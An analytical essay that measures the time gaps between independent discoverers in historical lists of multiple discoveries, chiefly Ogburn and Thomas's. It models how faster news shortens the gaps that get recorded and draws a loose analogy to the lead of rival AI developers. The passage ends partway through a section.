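# How far apart in time independent discoverers were, and what the gaps suggest about rival AI developers

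## What counts as a gap between discoverers, and how it is dated

Multiple discovery occurs when two or more people make the same discovery or invention without learning it from one another. The best-known cases are the calculus (Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz), evolution by natural selection (Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace) and the telephone (Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray). The sociologist Robert K. Merton called such cases "multiples" in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), and the term is still used.

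Most writing on multiples is about whether discoveries are inevitable. The argument is that if several people discover the same thing independently, someone was bound to discover it once the necessary knowledge and tools existed and enough people were working on the problem. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas compiled nearly 150 cases in 1922. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy interprets such lists as attempts to show that several people are likely to have an idea at about the same time once it is close to existing knowledge.

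For that argument, it is almost enough that a second discoverer existed. How much later the second discovery came is a separate and harder question. Merton's multiples include discoveries made at practically the same moment and those a scientist makes anew, unaware that somebody else made them years before, so the gaps range very widely. Robin Whitty's *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2018) mentions two theorems on surfaces and volumes of revolution that historians credit independently to Pappus, around 300 AD, and to Paul Guldin and other scholars of the early seventeenth century.

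### The terms

The *gap* is the time between the first and second independent discoverers. Where three or more people made the discovery, the *span* is the time between the first and the last. For example, Johannes Kepler classified the semiregular tilings of the plane (coverings by regular polygons that meet in the same way at every corner) in 1619. Whitty lists three rediscoveries, by Paul Robin in 1887, Duncan Sommerville in 1905 and Alfredo Andreini in 1907, so the gap is 268 years and the span is 288. Whitty calls the last two rediscoveries simultaneous, which is fair because they were only two years apart.

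*Independence* means that the later discoverer did not get the result from the earlier one, directly or through somebody else. Historians can seldom prove this, and sometimes the discoverer cannot either. Merton gives the example of the statisticians W. Allen Wallis and Harry Roberts, whose 1956 textbook numbered each table by the page it appeared on. An economist wrote to Wallis that a 1932 statistics handbook had done the same. Wallis replied that he was nearly certain he had the handbook in his office, that he did not recall ever looking into it, and that he might well have seen the system, forgotten it and thought it up again. The numbering system may therefore have been invented twice, 24 years apart, or Wallis may have unknowingly taken it from the handbook.

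Independence is clearer when the later discoverer could not have seen the earlier result. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, drawing on Merton's work, recounts that the eighteenth-century chemist and physicist Henry Cavendish made many discoveries that remained unknown after his death and that others later made again. Distance can also prevent borrowing. Takakazu Seki in Japan and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland both discovered what are now called the Bernoulli numbers, and Whitty cites a study of possible contacts between the two mathematical cultures that concludes the discoveries were independent.

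*Communication delay* is the time before news of a discovery reaches others working on the same problem. Until the news arrives, a second person can make the discovery independently. Afterwards, they can only copy, check or extend it. A *forestalled discoverer* is someone who would have made the discovery but stopped on learning that it existed. Such people leave little trace, since, as Merton points out, historians usually know which scientists solved a problem but not how many others were still working on it. He argued that most discoveries with only one discoverer would have been multiples if news had not stopped the others. The historian John Hedley Brooke notes that Merton offered scientists' anxiety about priority as evidence for this. Whether or not Merton was right about most discoveries, it seems clear that news prevented some second discoveries, and that long gaps are more likely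 to be missing because they leave more time for news to arrive.

A *follower lag* is the time a rival takes to match a first success, whether or not the rival learned from it. The same interval is the first team's *lead*. A competitor that reads the first team's paper, takes apart its product or hires away its engineers has a follower lag, but there is no gap as defined here because the second discovery isn't independent.

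### Which event to date

A discovery usually involves several events, which may include a conception, a working proof or device, a private disclosure to colleagues, a patent filing and a publication. Years can separate any of these, even within a single career. Merton quotes Kepler as saying that he had predicted something like his third law of planetary motion 22 years before he wrote, saw what he called the first ray of light less than 18 months before, and had the full result three months before. Otto Loewi, who showed by experiment that nerves pass on impulses chemically, told a congress how the idea had come to him in the night, and a former student reminded him that he had reported the basic idea eighteen years earlier. A gap of a few years between two discoverers therefore means little unless it is clear which events were compared.

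The calculus is the standard warning that the order of discoverers can depend on which event is dated. According to Ione (1999), in *Multiple Discovery*, Newton developed his version several years before Leibniz, but Leibniz published first. Both ways of dating are valid, since the gap in development measures how long one man had the method to himself, and the date of publication shows how soon everyone else could use it.

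Dating natural selection by its first public presentation gives a gap of zero days, because the Linnean Society in London heard Darwin's and Wallace's work together, in a joint paper, on 1 July 1858. The gap is zero because of how the theory was announced, and it doesn't show when either man had the idea. Darwin had worked out his theory years before he received Wallace's account of it, and in a letter that Merton quotes he complained of losing a "priority of many years' standing". Nothing Darwin did after receiving Wallace's manuscript could count as independent of Wallace, so only his earlier work can establish that this was a multiple.

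The telephone is usually dated by patent filing, and Edge's *Kaleidoscopic Discovery Engine* relates that Bell and Gray filed on the same day. Filing dates are useful because they are officially recorded and exact to the day. But an inventor can hurry or delay a filing, so one of two inventors who filed on the same day may have had the idea long before the other. A filing date also does not show when a usable telephone service existed. Ione notes that the invention also required switching devices, amplifiers, transformers and transmission mechanisms, and a historian who dated the telephone from the first practical system would need quite different dates. The telephone is also a poor guide to the usual interval between discoverers, because it is famous partly for the coincidence of the filings.

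Publication dates can also mislead, because they depend on printers, editors and heirs. Seki's work on the Bernoulli numbers appeared in 1712 and Bernoulli's in 1713, both posthumously. The one-year gap therefore reflects how quickly other people published the work, rather than when the two men made the discovery. Whitty adds that Bernoulli's book would arguably have come out somewhat earlier than Seki's if the Bernoulli family had not quarreled.

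The choice of event can even determine whether a discovery counts as a multiple. In 1977 Fiorini and Wilson proposed a conjecture in graph theory (the mathematics of networks), and S. Fisk made the same conjecture at about the same time. Tom Fowler, a doctoral student, proved it in 1998 using a difficult method that few people had mastered. Whitty thinks a second proof that year was very unlikely. The case is therefore a multiple, with a gap near zero, only if the event being dated is the conjecture rather than the proof.

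Which event to date depends on the question. The working proof or device seems best for measuring how long a first discoverer had something that nobody else had. Publication suits questions about how news spread. The worst option is to date rival discoverers by different events. A historian who dates Newton by his notebooks and Leibniz by his first printed paper will make the gap too long. This mistake is easy to make because diaries and notebooks probably survive more often for famous discoverers than for the obscure rivals historians compare them with.

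### Three further choices

The first is whether to report the gap between the first two discoverers or the span from the first to the last. These are the same when there are only two discoverers, but with more they differ for reasons unrelated to the field or period. Suppose each discoverer's date is equally likely to fall anywhere in a twelve-year window. With two discoverers, the expected gap and span are both four years. With five, the expected gap drops to two years and the expected span rises to eight. (For *n* discoverers in a window of length *T*, the expected gap is *T*/(*n* + 1) and the expected span is *T*(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1).) Real discoveries are not spread this evenly, but in general extra discoverers can only lengthen the span and tend to shorten the gap. A list of spans will therefore make it look as if the first discoverer was alone longest on the problems with the most discoverers,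 when that time tends to be shorter there.

The second choice is the unit of time. Historical lists often give only years. Several observers discovered sunspots independently in 1611, so a list in whole years records a gap of zero, whether the first two discoveries were a day or eleven months apart. A recorded gap of one year, such as 1712 to 1713 for the Bernoulli numbers, can mean anything from a day (31 December to 1 January) to just under two years. A true gap of six months will be recorded as zero about half the time and as one year the other half. If the events fall evenly through the calendar, these errors cancel in an average over many cases, but not in a count of gaps shorter than a year, which is the relevant measure for anyone interested in leads of a few months.

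The last and probably hardest decision is how alike two results must be to count as the same. Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently proved a theorem about groups of permutations in 1979, so under a strict standard the gap is less than a year. But most of the theorem's content is already in a book that Camille Jordan published in 1870, which other mathematicians had overlooked. If most of the content is enough for a match, Jordan becomes the first discoverer, 109 years ahead of O'Nan and Scott. The date for the Bernoulli numbers also depends on the standard, because they were essentially present, though not explicit, in a formula of 1631.

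A looser match can also shorten a gap, by including a second discoverer who would otherwise not qualify. Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson reported the max-flow min-cut theorem, a result about how much a network can carry, in 1954. Anton Kotzig independently proved a restricted version in his 1956 doctoral thesis. If the restricted version counts, the gap is two years. Otherwise, the gap runs until someone else proved the full theorem, and if no one did, there is no gap to measure.

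The decision is even less clear-cut outside mathematics. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, but Ione reports that two men in Pennsylvania had made similar pictures six years earlier and filed them away. If a picture that nobody investigated counts as a discovery, Röntgen came second by six years; otherwise, he had no earlier rival on this evidence. Not counting such pictures seems better for this report, because people cannot use what they do not know they have, but reasonable historians differ.

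Thomas Kuhn raised a deeper objection in his study of the conservation of energy, which Whitty quotes. Kuhn denied that this textbook example of multiple discovery was really a simultaneous discovery. He saw separate experimental and conceptual pieces appearing quickly and in no particular order, which others soon put together into the theory. If that is right, there is no single event to date for each discoverer, and any figure for the gap is partly invented. Whitty suggests comparing individual theorems and proofs instead of whole theories, because they at least have statements that can be compared line by line. The drawback is that a theorem separated from its theory may not be what anybody cared about at the time.

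### Why the size of the gap matters

A second discoverer suggests that the first was replaceable, but only the size of the gap between them indicates how soon. A week's lead gives the first discoverer little advantage, whereas ten years may be enough to build an industry or a weapon on the discovery. People now ask how long it will take a second AI company to match the first one to reach an important capability, and how much of that time the first could use for caution, or how much it could gain by pressing ahead.

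Historical gaps bear on that question only indirectly. Rival developers read each other's papers and use each other's products, so the gap between them is usually a follower lag. The gap between independent discoverers is closer to the lead a developer would have if it kept its secrets. That gap also depends on how many others are working on the problem. Merton warned that nobody knows how many scientists, of what ability, must work on a problem to make its solution likely within a given time, and that with few enough of them a discovery may be "anything but inevitable" for a while. A developer with a working but unreleased system is in the position of Newton before he published, and an outsider who goes by release dates will date the start of its lead too late.

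## Gaps in the hand-compiled lists of multiples

Early compilers of lists of multiples wanted to show that discoveries do not depend on particular individuals. They used dates to support that case, not to measure gaps, and were inconsistent about which dates they gave. Their lists still allow a rough measurement of the gaps.

### Kroeber's examples

In *The Superorganic* (1917), the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber argued that the state of a civilization, rather than heredity or individual genius, determines which inventions appear in it. Part of his evidence was a single paragraph listing about a dozen parallel discoveries and inventions, some with the interval between them. Bell and Gray made their telephone filings hours apart. Louis-Paul Cailletet and Raoul Pictet liquefied oxygen in the same month of 1877, and John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier predicted the planet Neptune a few months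 apart. Kroeber even includes the South Pole, which two expeditions reached in one summer.

These intervals are all short, but Kroeber does not give one for every case. He credits the nebular hypothesis (the theory that the solar system formed from a cloud of gas) to both Immanuel Kant and Pierre-Simon Laplace without dating either man's work. The dates that Ogburn and Thomas later printed put Kant 41 years ahead. Kroeber also names five claimants to the steamboat without giving dates. A reader would estimate from Kroeber's paragraph that the usual gap was a few months, largely because he mentioned the interval when it was striking.

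Kroeber's dating of Gregor Mendel's discovery is stranger. Mendel reported his experiments on heredity in 1865, and biologists ignored them. In 1900 Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak independently arrived at the same principles within a few weeks of one another. Kroeber insisted that the discovery belongs to 1900 rather than 1865, because nobody could have made it earlier. That reduces the gap from 35 years to a few weeks. He also claimed that without these three men, six others would have announced the principles within a year. He named none of the six, so the claim shows only that he was confident in his theory.

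### How Ogburn and Thomas compiled their list

William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas's 1922 list has 148 numbered entries, dated from the 1420s (printing) to 1901 (the flying machine). Kelly (2010) writes that they combed through scientists' biographies, correspondence and notebooks, but Ogburn and Thomas said they worked from histories of the sciences and of mechanical invention (quoted in *The physicists philosophy of physics*, 2024). Their own account is presumably right, in which case the list depends on what earlier historians thought worth recording.

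Ogburn and Thomas put question marks beside doubtful dates and names in their list, and wrote "claimed by" where an invention was still in dispute. They admitted that one person's contribution was often more complete than another's, as Laplace's version of the nebular hypothesis was more detailed than Kant's. They left out cases where this difference seemed too wide, including the circulation of the blood, which would have added a gap of 45 years between Andrea Cesalpino (1571) and William Harvey (1616). They also wrote that most cases with widely different dates had special explanations, so they seem to have thought of long gaps as exceptions.

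Twenty-one entries lack the dates needed to calculate a gap. Seven have no dates, including the induction coil and the doubly flanged rail, and ten date only one discoverer. Three give a range of years too wide to separate the discoverers, such as 1832 to 1851 for mathematical tests of convergence. The entry on the air gun gives one of its two dates only as "prior to 1659". That leaves 127 usable entries.

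### A count of the gaps

This report's own count, which follows, uses the dates as Ogburn and Thomas printed them, including the doubtful ones. It uses the first year of any range and leaves out discoverers without a date. Three entries show the method.

| Entry | Dates in the list | Gap (years) | Span (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculus | Newton 1671, Leibniz 1676 | 5 | 5 |
| Laryngoscope | Babington 1829, Liston 1837, Garcia 1855 | 8 | 26 |
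| Principles of heredity | Mendel 1865; de Vries, Correns and Tschermak 1900 | 35 | 35 |

The gap in the calculus entry depends on which events are dated. Kroeber dated Leibniz to 1684 and Newton to 1687, which puts Leibniz three years ahead.

Applied to all 127 usable entries, the method gives this distribution:

| Gap | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same year | 47 | 37% |
| One year | 10 | 8% |
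| Two to five years | 24 | 19% |
| Six to ten years | 15 | 12% |
| Over ten years | 31 | 24% |

The median gap is three years, but the mean is almost ten because a few gaps are very long. Four gaps of 80 years or more make up about a third of the sum of all the gaps. In one of them, Henry Briggs used a particular method of calculating logarithms in 1624, and the list dates the next discoverer, Flower, to 1771.

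Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts* repeats a common claim about the list, that most of the 148 cases occurred within the same decade. This is true if it means that the first two discoverers were no more than ten years apart. They were in 96 of the 127 usable entries (76%), which is a majority of all 148 even if every unusable entry had a longer gap. In 88 entries (69%), the first and last discoverers were also no more than ten years apart. But ten years is a long time, and the claim would be equally true if every gap were nine years. It also leaves out the quarter of entries in which the first two discoverers were more than ten years apart.

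The results do not depend much on the counting rules. Thirteen of the gaps rest on a date or name that the compilers marked as doubtful, and dropping them lowers the median from three years to two and the share of gaps over ten years to 22%. Using the last year of each date range instead of the first leaves the median at three years, but individual gaps can change a lot. Adrien-Marie Legendre's work on elliptic functions is dated 1811–28 and Niels Henrik Abel's is dated 1826–29, so the gap is fifteen years counting from the first years and one year counting from the last.

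Errors in the dates themselves are harder to deal with. Ogburn and Thomas list Humphry Davy among those who solved the problem of respiration in 1777, the year before he was born. They date Lorenz Oken's theory that the skull consists of modified vertebrae to 1776, three years before he was born. Davy's date doesn't affect the count, because four other people are listed under the same year, but Oken's produces a fourteen-year gap that cannot be right. A full check against modern histories would probably find more such errors. The broad shape of the distribution seems reliable enough, but a difference of a year in the median means little.

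The list also gives only whole years, which obscures the size of the gaps. It puts Alexis Clairaut and Jean d'Alembert under 1747 for their work on the three-body problem (how three masses move under each other's gravity). According to Whewell, a nineteenth-century historian of science, they sent that work to the French Academy of Sciences on the same day. The Academy may partly explain the exact coincidence, since a common submission date would make rivals look closer than their work was. Rounding to years can also make a gap look longer. The list puts Charles Hall and Paul Héroult a year apart for the reduction of aluminum, while Kelly puts their discoveries within a month or so of each other.

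Gaps also differ by subject. Ten of the sixteen astronomy entries have a gap of zero. In the 22 usable entries on physics and physical instruments, the median gap is about eight years, and ten gaps are longer than a decade. One likely reason is that astronomers with similar telescopes were looking at the same sky, so William Bond and William Dawes could both find Saturn's inner ring in 1850. The physics entries include instruments such as the telescope and the thermometer, for which people made claims reaching back decades. There are few entries in each subject, but they suggest that a single figure for the gap between discoverers would hide differences between kinds of problem.

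### Merton and Barber's cases and the meaning of "simultaneous"

Robert Merton complained in 1963 that the study of multiples had hardly advanced in the forty years since Ogburn and Thomas. His own paper, *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), drew on a larger collection that he made with Elinor Barber. Li, Lin and Wu (2025) report in *Is Science Inevitable?* that this collection has 264 multiples between 1600 and 1950. They also point out that Merton's theory is difficult to test because such cases have to be identified one by one.

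Many of the best-known multiples, often called "simultaneous discoveries", were not simultaneous in the normal sense of the word. In the Ogburn–Thomas list, 63% of the usable gaps are at least a year on the printed dates, and 24% are longer than ten years. These gaps are a problem for the theory that a discovery is bound to come once the necessary knowledge exists. The theory easily explains why two people might succeed in the same year, but it is less clear why the second should need 35 years. *What's in a name?*, an article about a rediscovered concept in biochemistry, objects that the theory does not account for rediscoveries separated by years or decades.

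Merton wrote, in a passage quoted in *Revolutions in Chemistry*, that his theory did not require multiples to be simultaneous by the calendar. He called simultaneity by the calendar "only the limiting case". Discoveries far apart in years could still be close together in what he called social and cultural time, which depended on how much each society knew and how it was organized. Two countries might reach the same state of knowledge a century apart, so the same discovery would be due at a different date in each.

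This does not obviously help explain rediscoveries inside a single scientific community, but Merton had a separate explanation for those. He argued that a published discovery enters science only if other scientists notice it, and often they do not. The result is then lost among other publications until someone finds it again. On this view a late rediscovery supports the thesis, because it shows that the result never depended on one person. Merton also drew the practical conclusion that the extra discoverers in a multiple are not wasted, since each one improves the chance that the discovery will be noticed.

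Both arguments seem reasonable as support for the claim that discoverers are replaceable, but they give much less support to the claim that a replacement would have come along soon. Nobody can measure social and cultural time, and if Kant and Laplace can count as simultaneous when they were 41 years apart, it is hard to think of a gap that would count against the theory. Kroeber's redating of Mendel has the same weakness. Anyone interested in how long a first discoverer stays ahead has to count calendar years, and some of these leads lasted for most of a working life.

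The long gaps may also have arisen because some first discoverers were unusually able. *What's in a name?* cites the psychologist Dean Simonton's suggestion that premature discoveries come from great scientists whose abilities and backgrounds set them apart. Merton's view of genius is compatible with this. He thought that a scientist of genius did the work of a considerable number of lesser ones, so that other people would eventually repeat all of it, but no single person would. If so, the gaps after an exceptional scientist's discoveries should be longer than usual and should vary from one discovery to the next, as different people catch up on different problems. The lists cannot be used to test this, because the compilers did not record how able the discoverers were or how many people were working on each problem.

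### Which way the lists are biased

Most of the biases in these lists make the recorded gaps too short. One arises because priority disputes leave letters, pamphlets and lawsuits that historians can later find. Merton found that even scientists with a reputation for indifference to priority had usually fought over it. The surgeon William Halsted was supposedly indifferent, yet he wrote that he had anticipated all of a rival's work on cocaine anaesthesia by five or six years. Kroeber mentions years of polemics and litigation over the discovery of anaesthetics. But two people can only quarrel if both are alive, so this kind of evidence favours gaps much shorter than a lifetime.

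Obscure rediscoveries are easy to miss because nobody fought over them. *Re-inventing Willis* traces several mathematical models that scientists kept reinventing. One is the branching process, which describes how a family line or a chain reaction grows or dies out. Irénée-Jules Bienaymé and Antoine Augustin Cournot had discovered it by 1847, and Francis Galton and Henry Watson rediscovered it between 1873 and 1875, at least 26 years later. Both discoveries were old enough for Ogburn and Thomas to include, but the branching process is not in their list. Yule's process was rediscovered after 24 years and Simon's process after 37. These cases do not show how common long gaps are, because the study was looking for rediscoveries, but they show that a list based on general histories will miss some of them.

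Leaving out the undated entries has a similar effect, because people's lifetimes show that some of these gaps were very long. Ogburn and Thomas credit the principle of hydrostatics to Archimedes, without a date, and to Simon Stevin in 1608, a gap of more than 1,800 years. They date Girolamo Fracastoro's theory of infection to 1546 and give no date for Athanasius Kircher, who was not born until 1602. Johann Ritter died in 1810, 49 years before Gaston Planté's secondary battery, and Hermann von Helmholtz was born twenty years after Thomas Young's theory of color. Counting just these four would raise the share of gaps over ten years from 24% to 27%.

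The missing discoverers are a more serious problem than the missing dates. Forestalled discoverers, who hear of a discovery before they can make it themselves, never enter a list, and their absence can shorten the recorded gaps. Suppose that the second discoverer would need one year in half of all cases and twenty years in the other half, and that news forestalls nobody in the first group but four-fifths of the second. A perfect list of the remaining multiples would show one-year gaps in 83% of cases, when the true figure is 50%. Scientific institutions sometimes try to forestall people. Merton describes an American clearing house, the Bio-Sciences Information Exchange, that existed partly to spare scientists the distress of finishing work and then learning that somebody else had already done it.

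The lists also leave out teams that failed. If a group worked on a problem for ten years after someone else had secretly solved it, and then gave up, its lag was more than ten years. No list can include that lag, because there is no second discovery to put a date on. The rivals who did succeed will tend to be the faster ones, so the lists tend to understate how long a typical competitor would need. The omission matters less for estimating how long the fastest of many competitors would need, since a failed team affects that gap only when nobody else got there sooner.

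Some of the shortest gaps may be between discoverers who were not independent. *The physicists philosophy of physics* argues that half-formed ideas travel through a scientific community as gossip and casual remarks, and that people may not recognize what they have heard until someone is ready to act on it. Two scientists who publish in the same year may therefore have picked up the same hint. A strict historian would remove such pairs from the list, and most of them would probably have short gaps, because rivals who are active at the same time are more likely to have acquaintances in common.

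The net effect of fame is less clear, because it adds both very short gaps and very long ones. Famous discoveries often answered questions that many people were working on, which should make for short gaps, and some, like the telephone, are famous partly because of a near tie. But historians also search for the forerunners of famous people. The Ogburn–Thomas list includes Giovanni Saccheri for 1733 because of what Nikolai Lobachevsky did with parallel lines in 1840, and Giambattista della Porta has a claim to the telescope in 1558, fifty years before Hans Lippershey. It seems unlikely that anyone would have looked so far back for a minor figure.

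Loose matching, which counts a partial or different achievement as the same discovery, is the main bias that makes gaps too long. Della Porta's telescope may not have been much like Lippershey's, and the compilers conceded that Kant's nebular hypothesis was less developed than Laplace's. If the earlier person had only part of the discovery, the gap measures how long the idea took to complete, not how far behind the second discoverer was. Ogburn and Thomas tried to exclude the worst of these cases but kept some doubtful ones. A stricter compiler would cut many of the longest gaps, so the true share of gaps over ten years could be below 24%, even though most of the other biases suggest it is higher.

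## Whether gaps shrank as communication sped up

A discoverer in 1611 heard about distant rivals by letter or printed book, and one in 1900 could hear by telegraph within a day. Recorded gaps between discoverers might have shrunk as news got faster for two reasons, only one of which means that rivals really were closer together.

One reason to expect shorter gaps is that researchers share inputs. Ione describes multiples as the product of a community whose members constantly exchange their work. If those exchanges speed up, more people have the same facts and instruments at the same time, so they should finish closer together. The other reason is *truncation*, in which news of a discovery stops slower rivals before they finish, so long gaps drop out of the record even though nobody works faster. Of the two, only shared inputs would shorten the lead of a first discoverer who keeps a result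 secret.

### Dated cases from different periods

Individual cases are a poor guide to the trend, since many are famous for their coincidences, but they do show how news affects the record. The table below uses dates from Kroeber, Edge, Whitty and Wikipedia's *List of independent discoveries*. The dates for the electron microscope come from a survey of historic inventions by Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*

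| Discovery | Dates | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sunspots | Several observers, 1611 | Under a year |
| Liquefaction of oxygen | Cailletet and Pictet, 1877 | Under a month |
| Principles of heredity | Mendel 1865; de Vries, Correns and Tschermak 1900 | 35 years |
| Prime number theorem | Two proofs, 1896 | Under a year |
| Electron microscope | Team in Berlin 1931, Rüdenberg 1932 | About a year |
| Cocke–Younger–Kasami algorithm | Kasami 1965, Younger 1967, Cocke and Schwartz 1970 | About two years |
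| Cook–Levin theorem | Cook 1971, Levin 1973 | About two years |

The gaps show no obvious trend as communication sped up. The Cocke–Younger–Kasami algorithm, a method for checking whether a string of symbols fits a grammar, has a gap of about two years and a span of about five, even though its discoverers had telephones and jet travel. The gap between the sunspot observers was shorter, although news travelled much more slowly in their time. This is probably because the telescope was only a few years old in 1611, and anyone who pointed one at the sun could see the spots without having heard about them from someone else.

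The Cook–Levin theorem shows how a barrier to news can lead two people to prove similar results independently. The theorem states that all problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly can be translated into a single kind of logic puzzle. Stephen Cook proved it in Toronto in 1971, and Leonid Levin proved a roughly equivalent result in Moscow. According to Wikipedia, Levin's proof dates to 1973, and he did not know of Cook's because of poor communication between East and West. Whitty treats the two discoveries as simultaneous, so the real gap may be shorter than the dates suggest.

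Whitty also names two people much closer to Cook who could have proved the theorem. Jack Edmonds was barely seventy miles away in Waterloo, and Richard Karp had recently been Cook's colleague at Berkeley. Neither counts as an independent discoverer, presumably because both soon heard about Cook's proof. Levin probably made his separate discovery only because the Cold War limited communication between Moscow and Toronto. If Moscow had been as well connected to Toronto as Waterloo was, he might have heard about Cook's proof before finding his own, and the theorem would have had one discoverer and no gap.

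Slow transport explains Mendel's case less well, since biologists could have read his work at any time in those 35 years. Faster communication does not shorten the gap if nobody is working on the problem or recognizes the significance of what they read.

By the time de Vries took up heredity, the subject had changed, and he had a background that Mendel's first readers lacked. Brannigan recounts in *Reification of Mendel* that Darwin had thought parts of an organism throw off particles, which enter the germ cells and pass on changes acquired during life. Francis Galton's transfusion experiments cast doubt on these particles, and in 1883 August Weismann proposed that the germ plasm is independent of the rest of the body. De Vries rejected the travelling particles for lack of evidence and reworked the rest of Darwin's hypothesis.

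The dates also suggest that the chance of rediscovery rose sharply before 1900. If it had been constant since 1865, at an average of one rediscovery every 35 years, the probability of two more within two months of the first would have been about one in 90,000. Either the three rediscoverers had recently acquired the same inputs, or they were less independent of each other than is usually said.

Potter gives two more cases in which news existed but did not reach the right people. Francisco Salvá Campillo proposed an electric telegraph in 1804, and Samuel Thomas von Sömmerring and Francis Ronalds had developed their own by 1816. Samuel Morse began work in 1832, apparently without knowing about any of them. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a transistor-like device in 1926, and it came to light when Bell Labs went to patent its own transistor in 1948. Lilienfeld probably never built a working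 device, so this is not a 22-year gap between working transistors, but it does show that an idea can sit in a public patent file for two decades without reaching others working on the same problem.

### Brannigan and Wanner, and Simonton's reply

The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner studied the role of communication statistically. IsisCB, a bibliography of the history of science, lists two papers they published in 1983, *Historical distributions of multiple discoveries and theories of scientific change* and *Multiple discoveries in science: A test of the communication theory*. Simonton describes their model and his objections to it in *Abstracts 1-199*, a list of summaries of his own papers. By his account, the dispute was about how many people make each discovery, not how far apart in time they make it.

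The *grade* of a discovery is the number of people who made it independently. A discovery with one discoverer is a singleton, and one that somebody could have made but nobody did is a "nullton". The historian of science Derek de Solla Price had suggested that grades follow a Poisson distribution, which describes how many people succeed when many each have a small, independent chance. If the average number of discoverers is μ, the probability of exactly *k* discoverers is μ^*k* e^(−μ)/*k*!. With an average of one, 37% of possible discoveries have no discoverer, 37% have one, 18% have two, 6% have three and 2% have more.

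Simonton found in 1978 that this model predicted almost all the variation in grades in the lists by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. He inferred that many more multiples had occurred than were listed, especially ones with few discoverers. In 1979 he used 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors to test the model against two other explanations, genius and the spirit of the age. The chance model did best, followed by the spirit of the age.

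The Poisson model assumes that one person's success does not change anyone else's chances. Brannigan and Wanner proposed a version with negative contagion, in which each discovery makes another less likely, as one would expect if news of a discovery stops rivals. In a simple Poisson distribution, the variance of the grades equals their mean, and negative contagion makes the variance smaller. Simonton replied in 1986 that the mean and variance were almost equal in the data. In his own collection, in Merton's and in Ogburn and Thomas's, the contagion effect was small and slightly positive, whereas the communication theory required a negative effect.

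This seems to be good evidence against a large contagion effect in the grades, but weaker evidence that news of a discovery did not stop other people. Forestalling of that kind would lower the variance, but differences between problems raise it. If half of all problems attract an average of 0.5 discoverers and the other half attract 1.5, the overall mean is 1 and the variance is 1.25, even though no discovery affects any other. A forestalling effect of similar size could cancel this increase, and the data would look like a simple Poisson distribution. Problems surely differ in how many people they attract, so these differences probably hide part of any forestalling effect.

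Simonton's own simulations point to the same difficulty. In another 1986 paper, he built six models on the same basic chance mechanism, adding complications such as news of successes, news of failures and variation in the probability of success. All the models produced the same distribution of grades among multiples. They differed only in the number of nulltons, which cannot be counted because they are discoveries that were never made. Since models with and without communication produce the same grades, grades cannot show how much communication matters. Li and colleagues also found a long tail of discoveries with many discoverers in more recent data, which the simple Poisson model fits less well.

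None of Simonton's summaries of these studies reports how gaps changed between periods. The closest he comes is a remark in a third paper from 1986 that a contagious Poisson model adds a restriction on communication that "induces approximate simultaneity". He probably reasoned that once news of a discovery can end other searches, only those who finish before the news arrives can become second discoverers. A simple model can show how large this effect is.

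### How truncation shortens recorded gaps

After the first person makes the discovery, others are still searching, and together they succeed at a constant rate of *m* discoveries a year. The untruncated gap is the wait for the second discovery if nothing interrupts them. The probability that it lasts longer than *t* years is e^(−*mt*), and its average is 1/*m* years, or five years if *m* is 0.2.

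Now suppose that the news reaches everyone after a communication delay of *C* years, and that they all stop. The record will include a second discovery only if it came before the news, which has a probability of

1 − e^(−*mC*).

To find the average recorded gap, average the waiting time over only those cases in which it was shorter than *C*. This gives

1/*m* − *C*/(e^(*mC*) − 1).

The first term is the untruncated gap, and the second is how much truncation shortens it. The next table shows the results when the untruncated gap averages five years.

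| Communication delay | Share with a recorded second discovery | Average recorded gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 98% | 4.6 years |
| 5 years | 63% | 2.1 years |
| 1 year | 18% | 0.48 years |
| 0.1 years (about five weeks) | 2% | 0.05 years (18 days) |

When the delay falls from twenty years to one, the average recorded gap shrinks almost tenfold, even though the same number of people are searching at the same speed. A first discoverer who kept quiet would still be alone for five years on average. A historian who saw only the recorded gaps would conclude that rivals used to be more than four years apart and are now less than six months apart.

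When the delay is short compared with the untruncated gap, the average recorded gap is close to *C*/2, whatever the value of *m*. With a delay of one year, the average recorded gap is 0.50 years for a problem whose second discoverer would take fifty years on average, and 0.42 years for one whose second discoverer would take only one year. Recorded gaps are therefore almost useless for estimating how close the rivals were. The frequency of multiples is still informative, because the fifty-year problem would produce a recorded second discovery about 2% of the time and the one-year problem would produce one 63% of the time.

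The gaps in a modern list of multiples could mostly reflect how long news took to spread. Learning about the rivals also requires knowing how many comparable discoveries had only one discoverer. Ogburn and Thomas did not collect those cases, nor did Merton for his list of multiples.

One of the model's several strong assumptions is that the news reaches everybody at the same moment. If it instead arrives at an unpredictable time, with the same chance each year and an average delay of *C*, the share of discoveries with a recorded second discoverer is *m*/(*m* + 1/*C*) and the average recorded gap is 1/(*m* + 1/*C*). When the average delay falls from twenty years to one, the share falls from 80% to 17% and the gap from 4.0 years to 0.83. The gap shrinks by a factor of about five instead of ten, so the size of the effect depends on how news spreads, but it is still large.

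People also do not always stop when they hear of someone else's discovery. Someone who has nearly finished may publish anyway, and a company may carry on because it wants a product of its own. Their work can still enter the record, but it is harder to call independent. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanize rubber, but Hancock apparently started after taking apart a sample of Goodyear's rubber. Potter therefore leaves the case out of his count, and Hancock's delay is a follower lag. Faster movement of news and goods probably turned many would-be second discoverers into followers like him.

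Other discoverers who were beaten to publication leave little record. Kuratowski's theorem describes which networks can be drawn on a flat surface without any lines crossing. Orrin Frink and Paul Smith discovered it independently in the United States, but according to Whitty their result appeared only as a one-line abstract. Someone compiling a list of independent discoveries could easily miss that abstract, and a rival who was a few months further behind might have published nothing.

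### How shared inputs shorten real gaps

Faster news can also narrow the time gap between rivals before anyone has succeeded. Two people can finish at different times because one got the last necessary input earlier or because one worked faster after getting it. Better communication reduces the first kind of difference but not the second.

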